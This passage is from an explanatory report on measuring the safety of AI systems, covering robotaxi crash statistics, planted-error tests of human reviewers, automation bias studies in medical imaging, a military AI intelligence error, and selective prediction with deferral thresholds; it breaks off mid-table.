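Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles requires a record without deaths, so Waymo's 271 million miles do not mean it has almost passed their test. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. Few people would blame the Waymo, but the human statistics also include drivers who did nothing wrong. The 275 million figure is also based on a national death rate that covers freeways and country roads.

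### Tesla's million miles

Tesla has much less evidence. It announced on September 3, 2026 that its robotaxis had passed a million miles without a safety monitor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July, but it released no detailed safety data and no breakdown by city (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

Even with complete crash reports, a million miles of driving would be enough to answer only some questions. The table uses Waymo's human benchmarks for the first three outcomes and the national rate for deaths. Tesla operates mostly in other cities, so the figures are approximate.

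| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to show a lower rate | Chance that average drivers have none in a million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 2% |
| Airbag goes off | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 20% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 81% |
| Death | 0.011 | 275 million | 99% |

If Tesla's cars had no injury crashes, that would be reasonable evidence that they injure people less often than average drivers do. Eight or more would suggest they were worse. Any number from one to seven would be inconclusive, and even a fleet as good as Waymo's would have at least one injury crash about half the time. A million miles without a serious injury would provide almost no evidence about how often the cars seriously injure people.

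Outsiders can't tell whether cars from Tesla and most of its competitors are as safe as Waymo's. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that US companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, so nobody else can calculate their crash rates.

### Adding other kinds of evidence

A developer can count less severe events. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate from German figures that counting injuries instead of deaths cuts the data needed about a hundredfold. This assumes that minor and severe harm rise and fall together, and Waymo's fleet shows that they may not. If its serious crashes had fallen by the same 82% as its injury crashes, it would have had about ten by June instead of three. The injury figures therefore understated the reduction in serious crashes, but counting minor events would overstate the safety of a car that avoided minor bumps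 and occasionally failed badly. In 2023 a robotaxi from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, which a count of minor collisions wouldn't have predicted.

Simulation lets a developer study severe crashes without waiting for them to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. These reconstructions are useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but a simulation can't include crashes that only a machine would cause, such as the two collisions with the towed truck, unless someone thinks of them first.

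Engineers can also use evidence about how a system is built. They might, for example, install two systems so that harm occurs only if both fail. If each failed once in about 32,000 uses, and the failures were independent, both would fail together about once in a billion uses. But if their errors had the correlation of 0.6 that Gottschalk and colleagues found between image-recognition networks, both would fail together about once in 53,000 uses. Butler and Finelli had already objected that no practical experiment could establish independence at such low rates.

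A more careful method combines engineering evidence with a clean operating record. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start with *p*, the probability that a program has no fault that could cause a serious failure. Inspecting the design and the code gives engineers some confidence in this before the program flies. If there is a fault, let *q* be the chance that it causes a failure on any one flight. The probability of completing *n* flights safely is then

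*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The first term doesn't shrink however many flights there are, which is how this approach escapes the limits of testing alone. After *r* flights without failure, the probability of *n* more is

[*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ʳ⁺ⁿ] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ʳ]

Nobody knows *q*, so the method uses whichever value gives the worst prediction, which is why statisticians call it conservative Bayesian inference. A large *q* would probably have caused a failure already, and a tiny one is unlikely to cause one in the next *n* flights, so the worst value lies in between. If engineers are 90% sure that a program has no such faults and it has completed 1,000 flights, the chance that it completes another 1,000 is at least 97%, and the chance that it completes another 10,000 is at least 93%. If they are only 50% sure, the 97% falls to 83%, and with no prior confidence it falls to zero.

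To justify the 90% figure, Rushby and colleagues suggested asking certifiers how many out of 100 comparable programs they believe might ever fail, or counting how many such programs have been in use without failing. The method also requires a program that could plausibly have no serious faults, which is believable for some aircraft software but much less so for an AI that learned to drive from data.

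### Letting a small fleet's record license a larger one

Rushby and colleagues used their formula to explain how regulators can approve a new aircraft after perhaps 1,000 test flights, although the type may eventually make hundreds of millions. At first, the regulator needs only enough confidence to cover the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months. If those fly without failure, their record supports a larger fleet for the next six months, and so on.

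Each expansion should be small compared with the record behind it. Waymo drove about 51 million miles between April and June 2026, as many as in the whole period of the IIHS study, but less than a quarter of its total up to then. Between late July and early September, Tesla added 620,000 unsupervised miles, more than one and a half times its previous total. But a small fleet limits the damage if the developer is wrong. At human rates, those miles would lead to about 0.1 serious crashes.

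The argument fails if the next step differs from the last. Miles driven on city streets are weak evidence of safety on freeways, and a major software update may invalidate the evidence from earlier miles. Waymo combines the crashes of all its software versions because separate results would rest on too few miles. Its record is therefore partly evidence about how the company develops and releases software. Early results in Atlanta, a new city with different roads, suggest that the record partly carries over.

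### Fields without miles or a human benchmark

Most organisations can count decisions, such as refunds settled or scans read, instead of miles, but the unit they choose has to match the harm. Suppose the refunds office has run its AI for 24 months without a faulty update that gets every request wrong. The AI has made 240,000 decisions, but there have been only 24 months in which such an update could have occurred. The upper bound on the risk is therefore about 12% a month, and each month with a faulty update would cost $4 million.

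A human benchmark is harder to replace, because few offices have measured their staff's errors. The refunds office could have clerks decide a random sample of requests without seeing the AI's answers, then judge the clerks' and the AI's decisions by the same definition of an error. Using different definitions would repeat the mismatch in the crash data, where companies report every scrape and human drivers leave out many of theirs. If the office can't measure its clerks' errors, it can use its break-even error rate, which doesn't depend on how well they decide requests by themselves.

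Minor errors can be a warning of expensive ones if both have the same cause. An AI that misreads amounts may overpay by $5 today and by $5,000 next month, but its small mistakes are little help in predicting losses to a fraudster who has found a phrase that always gets a payment. Replaying old requests, which is how an office would simulate the work, would miss that kind of fraud, just as a shadow test does. Giving a system more autonomy based on its own record is easier to apply in an office, and some hospitals hand over work to AI in stages for this reason.

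The conservative method suits simple safeguards around the AI, but it is of little use for the AI itself, which the office already knows makes mistakes. For example, an engineer could check every path through a short rule in ordinary code that stops all payments once the day's total reaches $20,000. The office could then be 90% sure that the rule has no serious fault, and a year of daily tests without a failure would add to that confidence. The rule wouldn't prevent wrongful refusals, but it would limit how much a faulty update could pay out before someone noticed.

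## Testing whether the human reviewer catches errors

The refunds reviewer's 60% catch rate and 1% false override rate have so far been assumptions. A real office has to measure both before it can work out whether review is worth its cost. Medical researchers have tested how well people correct an AI, but their results vary too much for an office to rely on a figure from any one experiment.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

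Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people notice when an AI they rely on stops working. Each of 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Only 11 of the participants, all of whom the paper calls physicians, were experienced doctors. Another 19 were doctors still working under supervision, and 18 were final-year medical students. The participants read beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had chosen its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

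Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Half of them, 24 people, had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. The accuracy of their initial answers didn't decline significantly, and once the AI began to fail, it was higher than the accuracy participants achieved with the AI's help.

Because the AI was wrong about all of the last ten recordings, 58% is also the participants' catch rate for that block. That is close to the refunds reviewer's 60%, but there were only two possible answers, so tossing a coin would have caught half the errors. On the first ten recordings, participants would have done better to accept all the AI's answers, since it was right 90% of the time and they were right 81%. They must have rejected at least about a tenth of its correct answers.

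Few participants realised that the AI had deteriorated. Afterwards, 6 of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it unprompted, and when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed it. People can evidently correct many individual errors without concluding that the system is broken. A refunds reviewer might likewise fix 60% of the errors from a faulty update and never report anything unusual to the manager.

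Making people answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which is meant to make people think before they accept a suggestion. In the study by Schlicker and colleagues, people who answered first scored 52% on the last ten recordings and the others scored 65%, although the researchers had expected answering first to help. With only 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, this is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but it makes a large benefit seem unlikely. Those who answered first grew less confident in their own answers, though the answers were no less accurate, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

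The experiment can't show how often doctors would miss a malfunction in a hospital. Having no patient to examine and no vital signs to consult probably made the task harder for participants, though having no queue of other patients probably made it easier. The AI always got worse in the same order, over only 40 cases, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later scores. For the last ten recordings, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different sound as an extra clue that something was wrong, so they can't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the AI's wrong answers.

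### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

An earlier experiment found a much larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists use the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they were told came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

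| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated brain scans as clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when it pointed to an aneurysm that wasn't there. Very experienced readers rated them as clear in 19 of 30 readings either way, but 30 readings are too few to show that experts are immune to the AI's errors.

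Reviewers can also fail by rejecting an AI's correct warnings. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026), Playford, Brescacin and colleagues gave five cardiologists 200 heart ultrasound scans, half of them from patients with a severely narrowed valve. The AI, which the researchers had developed, flagged all 100 severe cases, but also 18 of the 100 patients without severe disease. The cardiologists recognised 79% of the severe cases unaided and 84% with the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with the AI, they rejected its correct warning about one time in six, though accepting every warning would have meant misdiagnosing the 18 patients it wrongly flagged.

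Every radiologist in Dratsch and colleagues' study saw AI suggestions throughout, so we don't know how they would have rated the misleading cases unaided. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and few hospitals would keep using an AI with that error rate. In the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments like this one as a source of hypotheses, because they don't establish how large the effect is in practice.

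People also behave differently when a test contains many abnormal cases. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used a set of mammograms with far more cancers than usual. Radiologists who read these mammograms without AI found many more of the cancers than the original screening had, but also raised many more false alarms. A laboratory test full of errors may therefore make reviewers look more alert than they are at work.

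The best evidence from live use is more encouraging. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings, which would include many that the readers had missed, were no more common with AI support. MASAI shows that people and an AI can work well together, but it measured their combined performance, not how often radiologists corrected the AI's mistakes.

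### Planting known errors

A deployer can measure how often its own reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among the decisions they review. It has to plant them because it can see which decisions a reviewer changed but not which errors the reviewer missed.

1. Prepare 50 wrong decisions. Errors that the AI has really made are best, but the office's test of 250 cases found only six. It would have to make most of the 50 by altering correct decisions to resemble the real errors, including some that a reviewer could find only by opening the bank or warehouse records.
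2. Spread them through the ordinary queue over a month, in the same format as everything else. Fifty among 10,000 requests add one error in 200, which is too few to change how hard reviewers look.
3. Have the software intercept each planted case after the reviewer finishes, so that no customer gets a wrong refusal and no money goes out.
4. Tell reviewers that the office runs such tests and won't punish a miss, but not when the tests happen or in which cases.
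5. Count an error as caught only if the final decision is right.

Recording how the reviewer went wrong also helps. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with radiology residents, counted an answer as automation bias only if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. A refunds reviewer who approves the AI's $500 payment on an $80 claim probably hasn't checked it. A reviewer who changes the payment to $90 has checked it but made a different mistake, and may need a clearer policy more than a reminder to pay attention.

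If the reviewers catch 30 of the 50 errors, their estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from roughly 45% to 74%. The interval again comes from Clopper and Pearson's method, but this time we calculate both ends, because the office needs to know how good the reviewers might be as well as how bad. In Excel, with *k* errors caught out of *n*, BETA.INV(0.025, *k*, *n*−*k*+1) gives the lower end and BETA.INV(0.975, *k*+1, *n*−*k*) gives the upper.

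That range matters because the office's break-even error rate is 4.9% if the catch rate is 45%, but 3.0% if it is 74%. An AI that is wrong 4% of the time could be above or below break-even. Catching 120 of 200 planted errors would narrow the range to 53–67%. If several reviewers share the planted errors and some are much better than others, the measured catch rate applies to that team as a whole and may change when someone leaves.

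Estimating the false override rate takes more cases because the rate is so low. If reviewers wrongly change 5 of 500 decisions that the office knows to be correct, the estimate is 1%, but the interval runs from 0.3% to 2.3%. With a 60% catch rate, the break-even error rate is 2.6% at the low end of that interval and 5.7% at the high end, a wider range than the one from the test with 50 planted errors.

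Investigating the decisions that reviewers change in their normal work costs less. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers change about 395 decisions a month, and two clerks could recheck all of them for about $15,800. Finding 95 needless changes among about 9,500 correct decisions would put the false override rate between 0.8% and 1.2%. The office doesn't need an exact count of the AI's correct decisions, since nearly all of its decisions were correct.

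Schlicker and colleagues' results suggest testing separately whether anyone reports a repeated error. In one morning, the office could plant 20 requests for the same product, all wrongly refused because of the same misreading of the return policy, and time how long someone takes to tell the manager. A reviewer who corrects 12 of them without mentioning the pattern has a respectable catch rate but would provide little protection against a faulty update.

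### Why the override rate misleads

Many organisations track the override rate, which is easier to measure. This is the share of the AI's decisions that reviewers change, and it counts both good and bad changes. The table shows three reviewers at the refunds office, all checking an AI that makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions. Each reviewer changes 395 decisions.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
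|---|---|---|---|
| The usual reviewer | 300 | 95 | 295 |
| A poor reviewer | 100 | 295 | 695 |
| Someone who changes decisions at random | 20 | 375 | 855 |

All three have an override rate of 3.95%, but the second and third end with more wrong decisions than the AI made. A low override rate is equally ambiguous, as it was for the Durham officers who used HART.

According to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), under European and British data-protection guidance an algorithm's decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with it too often. Frequent agreement is a sensible reason to investigate, but a low agreement rate is a poor target. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 99% of the time, and could disagree more often only by overturning correct decisions.

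The override rate is still useful as an alarm. If reviewers normally change 4% of decisions and one day change 12%, the manager should find out why, even if no reviewer has noticed a pattern.

### What reviewers saw in a false intelligence report

Planted errors test a reviewer who knows that the work comes from an AI, but in a large organisation the person who approves it may not know that. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) revealed a case from spring 2026, during the US war with Iran. A report had circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

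Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command gave intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest to a chatbot, which drew on both public sources and classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst had AI write up this result in the military's standard format for such reports, then sent it out.

The commanders therefore saw a finished report in the usual format, with no sign that a chatbot had supplied its main conclusion. They treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, says officials then examined the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's part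 in it, and called off the operation.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who knew the answer came from a machine and passed it on, better than it fits the commanders, who didn't know a machine was involved and trusted a colleague and a familiar format. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing much less of where the data came from.

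CNN relied on four anonymous sources and couldn't establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon didn't comment. The sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common standard for catching them. Nobody has published a count of these errors, so we can't tell from this case how often such reports are wrong.

It does show that adding approvers may not add checks. Several people handled the claim about the cargo, but it seems that nobody after the analyst compared it with the underlying intelligence until the last moment. The same thing would happen in the refunds office if a supervisor signed off refusals after reading only the AI's summary for the reviewer. A planted-error test should therefore start where the AI's output enters the organisation and follow the error through every later approval to find out which could have stopped it.

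### Ways to raise the catch rate

The officials found the error about the ship by going back to the sources. A deployer can make that routine by attaching the original evidence to every case and marking what an AI wrote. Reviewers also have to use the evidence. In the heart-sound experiment, participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, but many still accepted wrong answers. The refunds office might require the reviewer to enter the delivery date from the warehouse record before approving a refusal. This would add about a minute, and the office could use planted errors to test whether the step is worth the time.

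Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to ask reviewers for their own judgement before they see the AI's output. Schlicker and colleagues found no benefit, although an earlier study that they cite, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, concluded that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance. Letting reviewers revise their first judgement may weaken the safeguard. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and then reconsidered. Some changed a rating because the output drew their attention to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

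An office could avoid this by keeping the reviewer's first answer. The reviewer would decide without seeing the AI's decision, and software would send any disagreement to a second person. When the AI in the heart-sound experiment was failing, people's first answers were better than their revised ones, so this method might have caught more errors. The experiment didn't test it, though. A reviewer who decides each refund from scratch would also probably cost more than $5 a case.

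Dratsch suggested showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America. These are proposals rather than results. Showing probabilities can help only if the AI assigns lower ones to its wrong outputs, which the office would have to check first. General warnings seem to do little. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which clinicians followed incorrect advice about chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI. Explanations can make people trust incorrect recommendations more, as they did in experiments Green cites.

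Limits on workload make sense, but reviewers may not use the time they are given. In the study of the cancer-rich set of mammograms, AI support cut the average reading time from 21 seconds to 13, and the share of cancers that radiologists found fell by 7%, though they also raised fewer false alarms. If the refunds office pays for ten minutes a case and the reviewer spends two, hiring more reviewers won't help much. The office can compare the catch rate on planted errors at the start and end of a shift, or on busy and quiet days, and set a daily limit at the point where the rate begins to drop.

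A second reviewer for every case is expensive. Two refunds reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if they miss errors independently. But if either can change a decision, they would also wrongly override about 2% of the AI's correct decisions. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the second reviewer would cost another $50,000 a month and reduce wrong decisions only from 295 to about 270. The reduction would be smaller if both reviewers saw the AI's answer and made the same mistakes.

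The second reader could instead check only the 395 decisions that the first one changed, for about $2,000 a month. If this person catches 60% of the first reviewer's 95 mistakes and wrongly reverses 1% of the 300 good corrections, the check would prevent about 54 wrong decisions, a benefit of $21,600. It would not catch the 200 errors that the first reviewer missed, but it is a much better use of a second person's time, and it also gives the office its measurement of the false override rate.

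### Green's case against oversight rules

Green thinks policymakers have relied on human review without asking whether it works. He examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms, including laws, bills and official guidance. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight, which none of them defines. Most of the research he reviewed suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies require. For example, London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges regularly depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores recommended release.

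His larger objection is that a requirement for human review lets an agency adopt an algorithm that is too inaccurate or unfair to use alone. The public gets a false sense of security, and blame shifts from the leaders who chose the system to the front-line staff who operate it, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone. Green's example is a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score of the risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence in that case partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use scores if they may only inform decisions that judges would have reached anyway, because scores can't improve decisions without influencing them.

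The refunds office could make the same mistake with its break-even formula. If the AI were wrong 10% of the time, review would save $154,000 a month and still leave 490 wrong decisions. That saving is a good reason to keep the reviewer but doesn't justify keeping the AI. The office also has to ask whether it could improve the AI, or whether clerks would do better without it.

Other evidence, some of which Green acknowledges, is more favourable to human review. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who screen reports of child neglect and abuse with the help of a risk score, overrode many of its errors. In MASAI, radiologists with AI support outperformed pairs of radiologists without it. The kind of task probably matters as well. A refunds reviewer can look up the delivery date, and the office can say afterwards which planted errors got through, but a judge has no way to check whether a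 defendant will reoffend and may never learn whether overriding the score was right.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the planned oversight works and publish the evidence for public approval. He doesn't want to abolish human review or ban algorithms. People who believe well-designed review can work should have little trouble accepting the proposal, since a planted-error test could supply much of the evidence. They may reasonably object to the delay when the existing process is bad and waiting also harms people.

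Under such a requirement, it would also matter who chooses the planted errors. An agency that wants to adopt an algorithm has an incentive to plant obvious ones, and could report a 90% catch rate from reviewers who would miss almost every subtle error. An outside auditor should choose them, or at least see the full list before accepting the result.

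## Letting the AI decide only the cases it is surest of

The refunds reviewer catches 60% of errors wherever they occur, so the reviewer will catch more errors by spending time on requests the AI often gets wrong than on requests it almost always gets right. To do this, the office has to identify the error-prone requests before anyone checks them. Many AI systems attach a score to each decision, such as the probability the system assigns to its own answer. The office can let the AI decide requests with high scores and pass the others to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction and have studied it since the 1950s.

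### How a threshold divides the work

1. The AI decides each request and gives its decision a score.
2. If the score reaches a threshold that the office has set, the decision takes effect.
3. If it doesn't, the office defers the request, which means that a person handles it.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses two measures. Coverage is the share of cases the AI decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores track accuracy, also lowers selective risk.

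Suppose the refunds AI is wrong 5% of the time overall and scores its decisions from 0 to 100. The costs in the table assume that the reviewer sees the AI's proposed decision on each deferred request and has the usual catch rate and false override rate.

| Threshold | Requests the AI decides | Its errors among them | Error rate among them | AI's error rate on deferred requests | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
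| None (AI acts alone) | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | – | $200,000 |
| 80 | 9,000 | 270 | 3% | 23% | $152,900 |
| 90 | 8,000 | 120 | 1.5% | 19% | $125,300 |
| 95 | 6,000 | 30 | 0.5% | 12% | $121,300 |
| 99 | 3,000 | 6 | 0.2% | 7% | $142,500 |
| Review everything | 0 | – | – | 5% | $168,000 |

A threshold of 95 is the cheapest, and saves about $46,700 a month compared with reviewing everything. The 2,000 requests that score between 90 and 95 contain 90 errors, a rate of 4.5%, so reviewing them is worth the money because the break-even rate is 3.7%. The AI is wrong on only 0.8% of the 3,000 requests that score between 95 and 99, so reviewing those isn't. The average error rate across all the AI's own decisions is a poor guide, because with a threshold of 90 it is only 1.5%, well under break-even, even though the requests between 90 and 95 are worth reviewing. The office should instead look at the error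 rate just above the threshold, and stop raising the threshold once that rate drops below break-even.

The scores only have to put the cases in roughly the right order, not be accurate probabilities, because the office can measure the error rate above any threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on a network that sorted small photographs into ten categories and got about 6.5% of them wrong. When they limited the error rate to 2%, the network classified 85% of the photographs and got 1.5% of those wrong. At a limit of 1%, it still classified 79%.

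### When the rate among accepted cases misleads

The error rate among the cases an AI decides can be very low just because the problem it is meant to detect is rare. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of AI systems that clear normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. In an Indian study of about a million scans, the AI cleared 99.8%, and only 0.1% of those were abnormal, but it cleared a third of all the abnormal scans. In a British study of 3,887 scans, the AI cleared only 15%, and 2.2% of those were abnormal, but it cleared only 0.4% of all the abnormal scans. Most patients would prefer the second system, although its error rate among cleared scans is about 20 times higher.

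A deployer therefore needs to know both the AI's error rate among the cases it decided and the share of all serious cases it let through. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use. That seems premature, since only two of the 11 studies followed patients' scans as they arrived, and the larger one was Vasilev's own.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

The refunds table assumes that the office knows the error rate at each score, but the office has to estimate those rates from test cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv test a series of thresholds on cases with known answers. For each threshold, they calculate an upper bound on the error rate among cases that score above it, and they look for the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit. Since one of several thresholds may pass by luck, they require a higher confidence level for each bound. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention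 in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses a similar procedure to decide which of a language model's answers to release.

This takes more test cases than a test of the whole system, because deferred cases don't count. To show with 95% confidence that the AI's own decisions are wrong less than 1% of the time, the office needs to check 299 of them and find no errors. If the AI decides 60% of requests, the office has to investigate about 500 requests. If it tries five thresholds and requires 99% confidence at each, it has to investigate about 765.

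Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, offers a different kind of guarantee. The office chooses the largest share of requests, *α*, that it will let the AI get wrong. It takes *n* calibration cases, which are past cases with known answers, and counts the number *k* that the AI would have decided wrongly at each threshold. A deferred case doesn't count as wrong. The office then picks the lowest threshold at which

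(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

Adding 1 to *k* counts the next, unseen request as an error, to be safe. If that request comes from the same source as the calibration cases, it is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1 cases, so its chance of being an AI error is at most *α* on average. With 250 calibration cases and an *α* of 1%, the office can accept one error. The AI should then make at most 100 wrong decisions in 10,000 requests, on average. That average is over all the calibration samples the office might have drawn, and an unlucky sample could give a worse threshold.

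The proof also requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises. The number of wrong decisions the AI makes meets this condition, because deferring a case can remove an error but never add one. The error rate among accepted cases can increase, however, because a higher threshold might remove ten correct decisions and no wrong ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the method can miss its target by almost any amount.

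*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) provides methods for limiting either total errors or the error rate among the cases the AI decides, and explains when each is suitable. Limiting total errors makes sense if the office can tolerate a fixed number of them. But an AI that decided only 100 of the 10,000 requests and got 50 of them wrong would satisfy a limit of 1% of all requests. A customer whose request the AI decided would care more about the error rate among the decided cases, which here is 50%.

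### When new cases stop resembling old ones

Both kinds of guarantee assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, observe that this assumption rarely holds in deployment. Suppose that at a threshold of 95, the AI decides 6,000 requests, 600 of them from abroad. It gets 18 of the 600 wrong and 12 of the other 5,400. After the holidays, the number from abroad triples while the total stays the same. The AI's error rate on the requests it decides rises from 0.5% to about 1.1%, although neither the AI nor the threshold has changed.

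Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested how changes in the mix of multiple-choice questions affected language models' error rates. With a single threshold for answering, models exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix shifted moderately. Setting separate thresholds by subject and difficulty eliminated the observed violations for two of the three models on one set of questions, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, some models answered no questions at all.

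Even before the holidays, the refunds AI was wrong on 3% of the requests from abroad that it decided. A guarantee about the average error rate did not protect those customers. The office could set a higher threshold for them if it had enough test cases from abroad to choose one.

### Taking the person's ability into account

A threshold on the AI's score does not account for whether the person receiving the deferred case will do better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of an AI that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. It would normally defer them to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at this, the AI should decide. They call their alternative learning to defer, and an ordinary threshold is the special case of it in which the person is equally good on every case.

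If *x* is the case, *y* the right answer and *m* the person's answer, the best rule for accuracy is to defer when

P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max P(*y* | *x*)

The left side is the chance that the person is right about this case, and the right side is the chance that the AI's best answer is right. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) introduced a standard way to train a model to follow this rule.

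The rule treats the person's time as free. If a refunds clerk decides a deferred request for $5, the clerk has to be at least 1.25 percentage points more likely than the AI to be right, because 1.25% of $400 is $5. Suppose the AI gets 90% of claims for damaged goods right and 70% of claims with receipts in a foreign language. The clerks get 97% and 65% right. The office should defer the damaged goods and leave the foreign receipts to the AI, the opposite of what a threshold on the AI's score would do. (It should probably also hire someone who can read the receipts.)

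This method requires a record of how the office's clerks decide cases with known answers without help, and few offices have one. People's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in a workshop. They correctly recognised 82.7% of the scans without cancer early in the morning, but only 71.7% by late morning. The paper's system uses a person's recent results to decide whether to send them the next case. It beat ordinary learning to defer in tests with simulated people.

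### Clearing mammograms in Córdoba

Breast screening is a good place to try selective prediction because screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in 100. The AI can help without being better than a radiologist overall. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes an older study in which the AI alone found 84.6% of the cancers and the average radiologist found 87.2%. When the AI decided only the scans it rated normal with high confidence and helped radiologists with the rest, the combination found 89.8%, with fewer false alarms than either alone.

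That study used old scans. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues tried a similar arrangement on new scans in Córdoba, Spain, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports their results. The trial included 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. A commercial AI called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. In the AI strategy, scans scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist seeing them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. Two radiologists also read every scan in the usual way, without AI, so both strategies were tested on the same women.

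| | Usual double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Scans that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

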